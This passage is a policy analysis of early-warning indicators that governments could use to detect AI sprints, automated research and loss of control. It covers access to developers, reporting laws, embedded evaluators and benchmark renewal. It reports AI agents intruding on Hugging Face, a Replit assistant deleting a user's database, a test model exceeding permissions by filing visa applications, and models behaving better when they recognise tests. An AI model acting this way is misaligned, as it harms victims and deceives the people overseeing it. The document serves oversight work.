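Judging by public evidence, neither China nor the United States was sprinting by autumn 2026. China's government had much more control over its researchers, and the American private sector had far more computing power. The strict indicators of a sprint therefore differ between the two countries. In China, the main one is the concentration of chips and researchers from several companies in a single project. In the United States, it is a government order covering computing power or training runs that companies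 already have.

### How watching can provoke a rival

Misreading the signs of a sprint could help cause one. Hannas and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in missiles. They fear that hype about Chinese AI could similarly build support for an unnecessary crash programme, and they hope monitoring would prevent it. Graylin worries in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the United States is basing its strategy on a partial understanding of the race, which could lead to outcomes far worse than the threat itself.

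An American crash programme could also alarm Beijing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, warns that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (as reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). When a Western visitor asked people in China what would make their government take AGI more seriously, one answer was a high-profile American state project.

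Mueller explains that accurate evidence might not be enough, because leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Fear that a rival is close to a disarming first strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to make such a strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. Persuading leaders of this could improve stability as much as better indicators would.

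RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. In its simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. If sabotage were the best choice whatever the other side did, learning that a rival was not sprinting would not change a government's decision. Indicators become useful when the two countries expect to interact repeatedly, because each can then reward restraint it observes in the other.

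Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may see a government's monitoring system as unfriendly and akin to espionage, although China has run a much larger one of its own since 1958. A government could limit the offence by attaching only small, reversible responses to the loose signs, such as asking the other government a question or checking more sources. It could also apply the same list to itself and publish the result. It would then have to keep publishing, since rivals used to seeing the readings might infer a secret programme from the silence, as Flyorov did.

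## Which signs are public and which need access to developers

A government could fill in an indicator list for a sprint scenario from its own files if it applied the list to itself, but companies hold most of the evidence for the other scenarios. Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that officials find the technology hard to follow partly because the government isn't developing it. Anyone drafting an indicator therefore needs to know who has the evidence and whether anything obliges them to share it.

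### Five classes of access

- *Open sources* are free to anyone. They include benchmark scores, company announcements, research papers and news reports.
- *Official or purchasable data* includes government statistics, company accounts, market research and satellite images.
- *Confidential reporting* is data that a developer sends to officials or an auditor and not to the public.
- *Embedded evaluators* work inside a developer and can look for things the company didn't think to report.
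- *Intelligence collection* is secret work by state agencies. It mostly covers foreign targets, because democracies restrict spying on their own companies.

The table puts each sign in the cheapest class that would show it reliably.

| Sign | Scenario | Class of access | Who could see it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark score of released models | Rapid jump | Open sources | Anyone |
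| Time horizon of released models | Rapid jump | Open sources | Anyone, with wide margins of error |
| Revenue of the leading companies | Rapid jump | Official or purchasable data | Investors, and others through press reports |
| Scores of unreleased models | Rapid jump | Embedded evaluators | The developer and some outside assessors |
| AI's share of research work | Automated research | Confidential reporting | The developer; the public only for Anthropic |
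| Split of computing power within R&D | Automated research | Confidential reporting | The developer; the public for one week at Anthropic |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automated research | Embedded evaluators | The developer |
| An AI system's attack on an outside organisation | Loss of control | Open sources | The victim, if it notices, then the public if it speaks up |
| Sabotage or escape attempts inside a laboratory | Loss of control | Confidential reporting | The developer and a few assessors |
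| Whether people can still check a system's reasoning | Loss of control | Embedded evaluators | The developer and a few assessors |
| Share of power and water companies that let AI act without approval | Loss of control | Official or purchasable data | Each company, for itself |
| New data centres and their power use | State sprint | Official or purchasable data | Anyone who buys the images |
| Well-known researchers at several companies falling silent | State sprint | Open sources | Specialists who know whom to look for |
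| Chips moving from several owners to one state project | State sprint | Intelligence collection | The state concerned, and perhaps its rivals |
| A secret decision to sprint | State sprint | Intelligence collection | The state concerned, and perhaps its rivals |

The public signs mostly show what AI can do and what companies spend on it, because companies publish test scores to attract customers and discuss spending to attract investors. All three signs of automated research need access to developers, as do the signs of misbehaviour unless an AI system reaches somebody else's computers.

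In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) think that growing automation is unlikely to catch developers off guard but could well surprise governments. Developers can count the code that AI agents write, see how long a task agents can take over, and ask staff how much the agents help. When the paper was written, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before release and had no way to track those that companies used internally.

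Access to developers affects when officials see signs as well as which signs they see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An official who relies on public models learns of new behaviours late, and the delay grows if companies wait longer to release their best systems.

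### What outsiders can estimate

Outside estimates work best for physical things. Researchers can trace most AI chips to the companies that own them, which is enough to notice a large secret stockpile but not to learn how the owners use the chips. An official monitoring automation would want to know how much of a company's computing power runs AI systems that do research, and outsiders can't tell that from the company's total.

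Estimates of capability are rougher. The top of METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is eleven times the bottom, a gap equal to about 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Officials can still follow the trend across many models, but a single estimate near a threshold should not trigger action.

The pace of progress inside one company is harder still to judge from outside. Fist and colleagues noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic relied on results from unreleased models, so an outsider who looked only at released models could have misjudged the company's pace by a factor of nearly two.

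Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from almost nothing to fourfold. Given that range, outsiders can tell that AI is speeding up the work but not how far along the process is. METR used a simple model to forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but the forecast extrapolates from trends and doesn't show how much companies have automated today.

Outsiders have almost no data for estimating misbehaviour inside laboratories. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and OpenAI may dispute how the state counted, but a tally from news reports that summer would probably have been far lower.

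### What the American government could see in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies. Much has changed since the study was published two years ago.

In the first scenario, a company uses a new AI system to automate much of its research. The previous system had made research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it ten times as fast. Safety staff ask to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because less careful rivals might overtake them. Within days or months, the system is far more capable than the people overseeing it, who rely on safeguards that earlier versions designed. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

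In the second scenario, a company pauses work on a similar system until it has adequate safeguards, and a foreign state steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company releases a model's weights despite its scientists' doubts about the safeguards. Within a few months, people find a cheap way around the safeguards and use the model to help make biological weapons.

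In the first and third scenarios, the developer's employees are the first to see the danger. In the second, the best early evidence is a foreign state's plan to steal the weights, which intelligence agencies might intercept. Public data would help very little in any of the three, although Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring online forums and unusual purchases of AI hardware.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. Wasil and colleagues found a large gap in these rules, because a developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside those tests, for example during training, had no duty to tell anyone. The order also didn't require companies to run tests, so a company that tested less had less to report. Government testers got access to unreleased systems only if companies agreed.

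Information could also get stuck inside the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why an AI system's skill at AI research was a security problem. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with employees at the leading companies and a hotline with trained staff. They also recommended resident inspectors, like those at nuclear power plants, who would attend company meetings and see security-relevant information.

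Since then the federal government has lost some of its access to information about developers. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and officials never finalised a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have made the reporting permanent. State laws fill part of the gap. Two companies have invited in outside inspectors, but these are private organisations. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still recommending that Congress empower the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, to place its own staff inside developers.

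The first scenario has become less hypothetical, since METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is close to the twofold speed-up that Wasil and colleagues gave the generation before the dangerous one. The figures aren't quite comparable, because METR's measures capability gains and the scenario's measures research speed.

### What laws compel

The European Union has the broadest power already in force. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance from any provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market. If a provider refuses or misleads it, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents.

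A warning office could not use Article 91 as a general monitoring tool, because the Commission must tie each request to compliance with the Act. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes and that are not essential to a product for others. A system that only did AI research inside a laboratory might therefore be exempt from such requests until its developer released it.

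California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

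However, companies write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 doesn't specify any metrics. It also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Fist and colleagues concluded that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion.

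New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026), so in December 2026 the state was not yet entitled to these reports. The shorter deadline can matter. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the intrusion, and the public knew by 24 July. If both laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell New York by 23 July but could have waited until 4 August to tell California. The value of Illinois' SB 315 for monitoring will also depend on how it defines an incident and whether it covers internal use.

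Several federal bills would go further. Fist and colleagues describe three that were before Congress in August 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model "when unprompted" shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.
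- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report security flaws or dangers to the public.

The second bill comes closest to making an indicator of automated research part of the law. The word "unprompted" could create a loophole, though, because a company that deliberately assigned its research to AI could argue that it had nothing to report.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the most intrusive scheme. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

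The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly enough to cover any case in which an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, changes its safety constraints without permission, pursues unintended goals, resists oversight or shutdown, or behaves unpredictably in a harmful way. The Replit assistant's deletion of a user's database would qualify, although Stix and colleagues class it only as a deviation. A broad definition is useful for collecting reports, since officials can discard trivial ones, but it is a poor basis for announcing an emergency.

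Investigators can also compel disclosure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide probe by the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents. California's count of 80 incidents also came with a lawsuit rather than in a routine public report. But investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, so they give little early warning.

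### Evaluators by invitation

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so a government cannot use it to make a company share data if the company stops cooperating.

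Anthropic and OpenAI had made their own pledges earlier that month. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

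Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. A reassuring report from the lowest level is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an alarming one.

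On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, which the table compares with METR's at Anthropic.

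| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and transcripts |
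| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto publication | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

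In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

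Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule may prevent some mistakes, but it works badly for the vague early worries that Wasil and colleagues hoped interviews would uncover. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

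Still, Apollo's plan could be very useful for monitoring. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Each claim could be used almost directly as an indicator, and evidence against any of them would indicate loss of control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

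Governments may still hear about problems late. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a possibly redacted version to the public, so officials are guaranteed only what the public gets. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, about as long as time horizons have recently taken to double. To get a warning in time to act, a government would need evaluators to report serious findings to it immediately, before the final report.

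### The case against wide access

Companies' most obvious objection concerns trade secrets, since how a company divides its computing power shows rivals what it is betting on. Anthropic says that some information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive and that other safety information could help malicious actors. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry-level technical facts already, so publishing them would change little. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies haven't matched.

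Industry totals can protect companies' secrets, but less well when few companies report. If three companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to get the combined total for the other two. Totals are better suited to incidents. From 2027, SB 53 requires California to publish an annual summary of incidents with identifying details removed. These summaries would show whether incidents were becoming more common without naming any company.

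Leaks are a more serious concern. The second scenario of Wasil and colleagues involves an insider, and every inspector is one more person who could become one. An office that held weights or training methods from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill seems most exposed to this objection, because it would let officials demand model weights. An indicator set needs counts, shares and dates, which are much less useful to a thief, and rarely needs weights. Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture and customer data from METR, and Transluce's team will work on OpenAI's premises and devices.

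Inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to work as an embedded evaluator and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

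A trusted auditor is the usual answer, but someone has to pay the auditor. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially independent and compares its arrangement with the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Public funding would bring evaluators closer to that model, but officials or favoured companies might misuse a new regulatory body, a risk that Fist and colleagues want to avoid.

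Reading employees' Slack messages would be valuable because it would show an evaluator what staff say to one another when they aren't preparing for an interview. Staff might hate it for the same reason. A reasonable compromise would be to limit access to work channels and leave out private messages.

Staff may also need protection from their employer. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear makes interviews less informative. It is also a good reason to set up a government hotline, which would let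 employees raise a concern without using a list their employer had approved.

### Flattering numbers first

As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies choose what to publish and when. OpenAI announced its automated research intern a month before outsiders learned how often its agents failed at much shorter tasks. Google risked no embarrassment by stating that its staff use AI in almost all their technical work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the share of computing power that goes to safety research, because the figure, 6%, is not especially flattering.

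A high share of AI-led research can be a warning sign, but it also attracts investors, so companies have a reason to publish it and perhaps to round it up. They have less reason to publish figures on defects in AI-written code or on decisions that nobody properly reviewed. The published numbers are therefore likely to cover automation more fully than gaps in oversight, and officials could see research speeding up without seeing whether people were keeping control of it.

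A missing report is useful evidence only if the company normally publishes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that defects are rising at a company that usually reports them every quarter. She expects it to publish 90% of the time if defects are steady and 20% if they are rising. A missing report is then eight times as likely if defects are rising, which raises her estimate to 89%. If another company publishes 10% of the time when defects are steady and 5% when they are rising, a missing report raises her estimate only to 51%. If every company had to report the same few metrics on fixed dates, a missing report from any of them would be informative.

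Outside reviewers can help by describing what readers can't see. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and explained how they differed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR saw five passages missing from the public report, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

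A redaction statement lets a government use a finding without seeing the secrets behind it, but its value depends on how much the reviewer could see. Such a statement on the Hugging Face attack would not have revealed the earlier warning signs, because OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only one week.

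## How an indicator set is kept current

Even with full access to developers, a government would have to keep replacing its indicators. AI systems outgrow some tests, other tests turn out to contain errors, and a few indicators become uninformative because companies or officials change their behaviour. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so an office that reviewed its thresholds annually could find most of them far below what the best systems can do. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* similarly argues that AI can make a three-year cyberdefence plan outdated before its first review.

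### How indicators wear out

A benchmark *saturates* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics test FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

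The rise was informative, but a system far better than GPT-6 Astra could now score only 2.4 points higher. The two scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected tier has 43 problems, down from 50. The correction can't plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points, but it could easily move a score of 45% past a threshold of 50%.

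Other benchmarks prove faulty before they saturate. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers the audit behind the decision. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. An official couldn't tell whether a model's true score was higher or lower than the published one. Epoch AI did not rate the benchmark "Flawed" until September, so an office relying on that rating would have kept using it for another six months.

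Indicators based on official wording can also stop being informative. Until September 2026, an American agency's use of the term "superintelligence" might have been a weak sign that the government was turning toward a state sprint. On 29 September, President Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its correspondence and other non-statutory documents, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. The term now appears in routine paperwork, so anyone monitoring official language has to drop it as an indicator or start a new baseline from that date.

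Test recognition is more dangerous because models tend to behave better when they know they are being tested, so an indicator can improve while behaviour gets worse. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of an evaluator's tests. It recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Its successor recognises 95% of the tests, also behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 0.5% of all tests. The published rate has halved, but the rate in unrecognised tests has doubled to 10%.

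An office could ask evaluators for the share of tests that a model recognises and its rate of misbehaviour in the tests it doesn't recognise. Neither number is very reliable, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Records of ordinary use are a better check, which makes Apollo's plan to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use especially valuable. Once models recognise most of the tests, a low rate of misbehaviour in the others shouldn't reassure officials.

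Publishing a threshold also changes how companies behave. They train for well-known benchmarks, and if crossing a threshold brings burdens, they have a reason to stay just below it. An American executive order of June 2026 created such a threshold. According to The Cipher Brief, the order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to work out, in classified settings, when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers are then supposed to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, though the arrangement is voluntary.

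Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish details of the evaluation framework. Secrecy makes a threshold harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether officials have raised it to let a popular product through. A sensible compromise would be to publish what the indicator measures, who owns it and when its threshold last changed, while keeping the test questions secret. The owner could release each old threshold once a new one takes effect.

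Semafor, citing Politico's sources, reports that the vetting would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software. A threshold defined by rank never goes out of date, but it misses any ability that has become common. If downloadable models match the best private ones after about three months, a model that officials vet in June might have an unvetted equivalent by autumn.

### What the drafters say about renewal

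The drafters have said little about how to keep the indicators current. When the Institute for Security and Technology published its seven indicators of loss of control in February 2026, Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* that monitoring behaviour nobody can fully explain is a responsibility and not a form of pessimism. She didn't set a review date or name anyone to do the monitoring, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the institute has followed through. One simple test is whether the institute adds the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened five months after publication, to its list of cases.

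Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics would need different reporting schedules. Officials should hear about subversion incidents within days, while quarterly figures would probably be enough for headcount, capital share and the distribution of computing power. Large developers already send summaries to California about every quarter, so quarterly reporting would add little work. The task list behind Anthropic's automation index dates from July 2026 and also needs updating.

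*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) proposes the most demanding timetable, with the federal government convening an AI risks council every week. The council would bring together technical leaders from the main American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The Oman Observer printed the essay in August without a byline or a note of where it first appeared. The writer mentions having led CISA from 2021 to 2025, which suggests the writer is Jen Easterly, the agency's director in those years.

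The council would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of downloadable and Chinese models. It would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for them was, and what the government should do now if that explanation were true. After each meeting, it would write a classified assessment setting out the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would have authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or raise the gravest risks with the president.

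Recording the evidence against each scenario is the best feature of the proposal, because it makes the council look for signs that distinguish one scenario from another. But the council would still need an indicator set, because members who began each week by looking for the most dangerous story would usually find something that fitted it, and only a list written beforehand would show which expected signs were missing. Company leaders would also help assess evidence about their own products.

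A weekly meeting suits incidents much better than slow-moving indicators. A company's revenue or its score on a combined index rarely changes meaningfully in seven days. Easterly wants the council to build on a CISA programme in which competing companies and officials shared information about cyber threats. She thinks the programme worked imperfectly and lacked a regular schedule and real consequences.

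### A renewal procedure

An office could deal with most of these problems in five steps. The numbers are suggestions, and officials should choose their own before they see any readings.

1. Fix the review dates in advance. Capability and automation indicators need a review every quarter. The scenarios need one every year, since events had largely overtaken one of the British government's first five in under three years.
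2. Name the events that bring a review forward. These could include a benchmark score above 80%, an audit that finds faulty questions, a change in how a company collects its figures, and any serious incident that no indicator covered.
3. Retire an indicator when it can no longer distinguish between scenarios. For a benchmark, that might mean that the best system is within five points of the highest attainable score, or that leaked or faulty questions could account for the whole difference officials care about. The office should keep the old readings and mark the last one it trusts.
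4. Run the replacement alongside the old indicator for at least two reviews, on the same AI systems. Only an overlap like this, which METR had when it enlarged its task suite, shows how much of a change comes from the measuring instrument.
5. Log every call. An entry should give the date, the reading, the conclusion officials drew and what would prove them wrong. At each review, someone who didn't make the call marks it as correct, a false alarm, a missed warning or undecided.

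The office should keep an indicator's log entries after retiring the indicator, so that it doesn't forget its misses, as can happen when graders drop old predictions.

### The procedure applied to SWE-bench Verified

Suppose an office had adopted SWE-bench Verified in April 2025 as a sign of a rapid jump and taken its threshold from *AI 2027*, which forecast that the best score would reach 85% by mid-2025.

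OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly without having seen the answers would score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to take the form that the faulty tests expected. The office's threshold was slightly above that score, so a model that crossed it might have memorised some answers.

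The mid-2025 review would have recorded a best score of 74.5% and found nothing obviously wrong. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, which would have triggered an early review at the 80% level, about two months before OpenAI published its findings. The office would have had good reason to examine the remaining problems closely, since faulty problems tend to be concentrated among those that strong systems still fail. An audit like OpenAI's would have put the best score within three points of the attainable maximum, so the office would have retired the benchmark.

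The overlap would have been harder, because the office would want to run the replacement on the models that had scored 72%, 74.5% and 81%, and companies might have withdrawn some of them by then. The office should therefore try out possible replacements while the old benchmark is still working well. The new problems should also be unpublished, so that they can't end up in training data.

The log would have had two entries to rescore.

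| Date | Reading | Conclusion at the time | Verdict after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 74.5%, against 85% in *AI 2027* | Progress is behind the scenario | Mostly stands, because the score was still 9 points below the attainable maximum |
| End of 2025 | 81%, against the 88% that forecasters expected | Progress is slower than forecast | Undecided, because only about 3 of the 7 missing points were attainable |

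Leaked problems may have inflated the scores, which complicates both verdicts. But the same forecasters had badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is some evidence that the second verdict was too relaxed. If many entries end up undecided, the office has probably written its indicators too loosely.

### Alarms nobody acts on

*Warning fatigue* sets in when officials receive so many alarms that they stop responding. A council that met weekly would be prone to it. If each meeting had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the council would average two or three a year and have a 93% chance of at least one. A council that met quarterly with the same error rate would have a 19% chance of a false alarm in a year, but it might hear about an incident three months late.

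Easterly lists disasters that followed visible warnings, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. She is right that institutions often discount evidence because acting early seems costly or alarmist. But her list includes only warnings that came true, so it can't show how many similar warnings were not followed by disasters. The log would show this, and its owner could attach the record to each new alarm. If one in four past alarms had been right, a minister who knew this could respond to the next one by asking a company for data, rather than ignoring it or declaring an emergency.

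Her remedy is to make one official accountable for deciding what happens next, so that alarms don't go unanswered in a committee. But an official who reads 52 classified assessments a year, most of them uneventful, is likely to develop warning fatigue. The council could meet weekly but send the official its assessment only when a reading crosses a threshold or a member formally objects to the group's conclusion.

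Officials may also set a threshold wherever it causes them the least trouble. Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, reports that Trump scrapped an order on reviewing new models hours before he was due to sign it, because he worried that it would hamper companies. He later signed a similar order with a shorter review. That may have been a fair compromise, but the burden on companies does not determine how long testers need. An agency that wants a bigger budget may instead prefer a threshold that is easy to cross.

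The simplest protection against changing thresholds to suit the readings is a rule that a new threshold must have a written reason and takes effect only from the next review. The office could also report readings against both the old and new thresholds for a while, to show whether the change removed a warning. Ministers should approve the thresholds, since how much risk to accept is a political decision, but they should do so before anyone knows the next readings.

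### Who could own a set at the end of 2026

In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

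The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's own report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

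None of these accounts describes a request for indicators. The closest thing is a reporting system that Michael is to build, which Stan says should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* reports that the force may also consider legally requiring companies to report such events and creating automated alerts.

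In Grabo's terms, this system would collect indications without any indicators. The force's first case shows the difference. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that a test model from Anthropic submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August, after submitting one in May. Officials processed none of them. Besides recording the 20 applications, as a list of incidents would, an indicator set would track whether the model had exceeded its permissions, which could count as unauthorised resource acquisition, and whether such cases were becoming more common relative to AI use.

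The force has called reporting a national security duty, but the UA.News account mentions no way of checking that companies comply and no penalty if they don't. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, citing a copy of the charter that Politico obtained, reports that the force will last 120 days unless Wiles extends it or hands its functions to another agency. Without an extension, it could commission an indicator set but would end before the second quarterly review.

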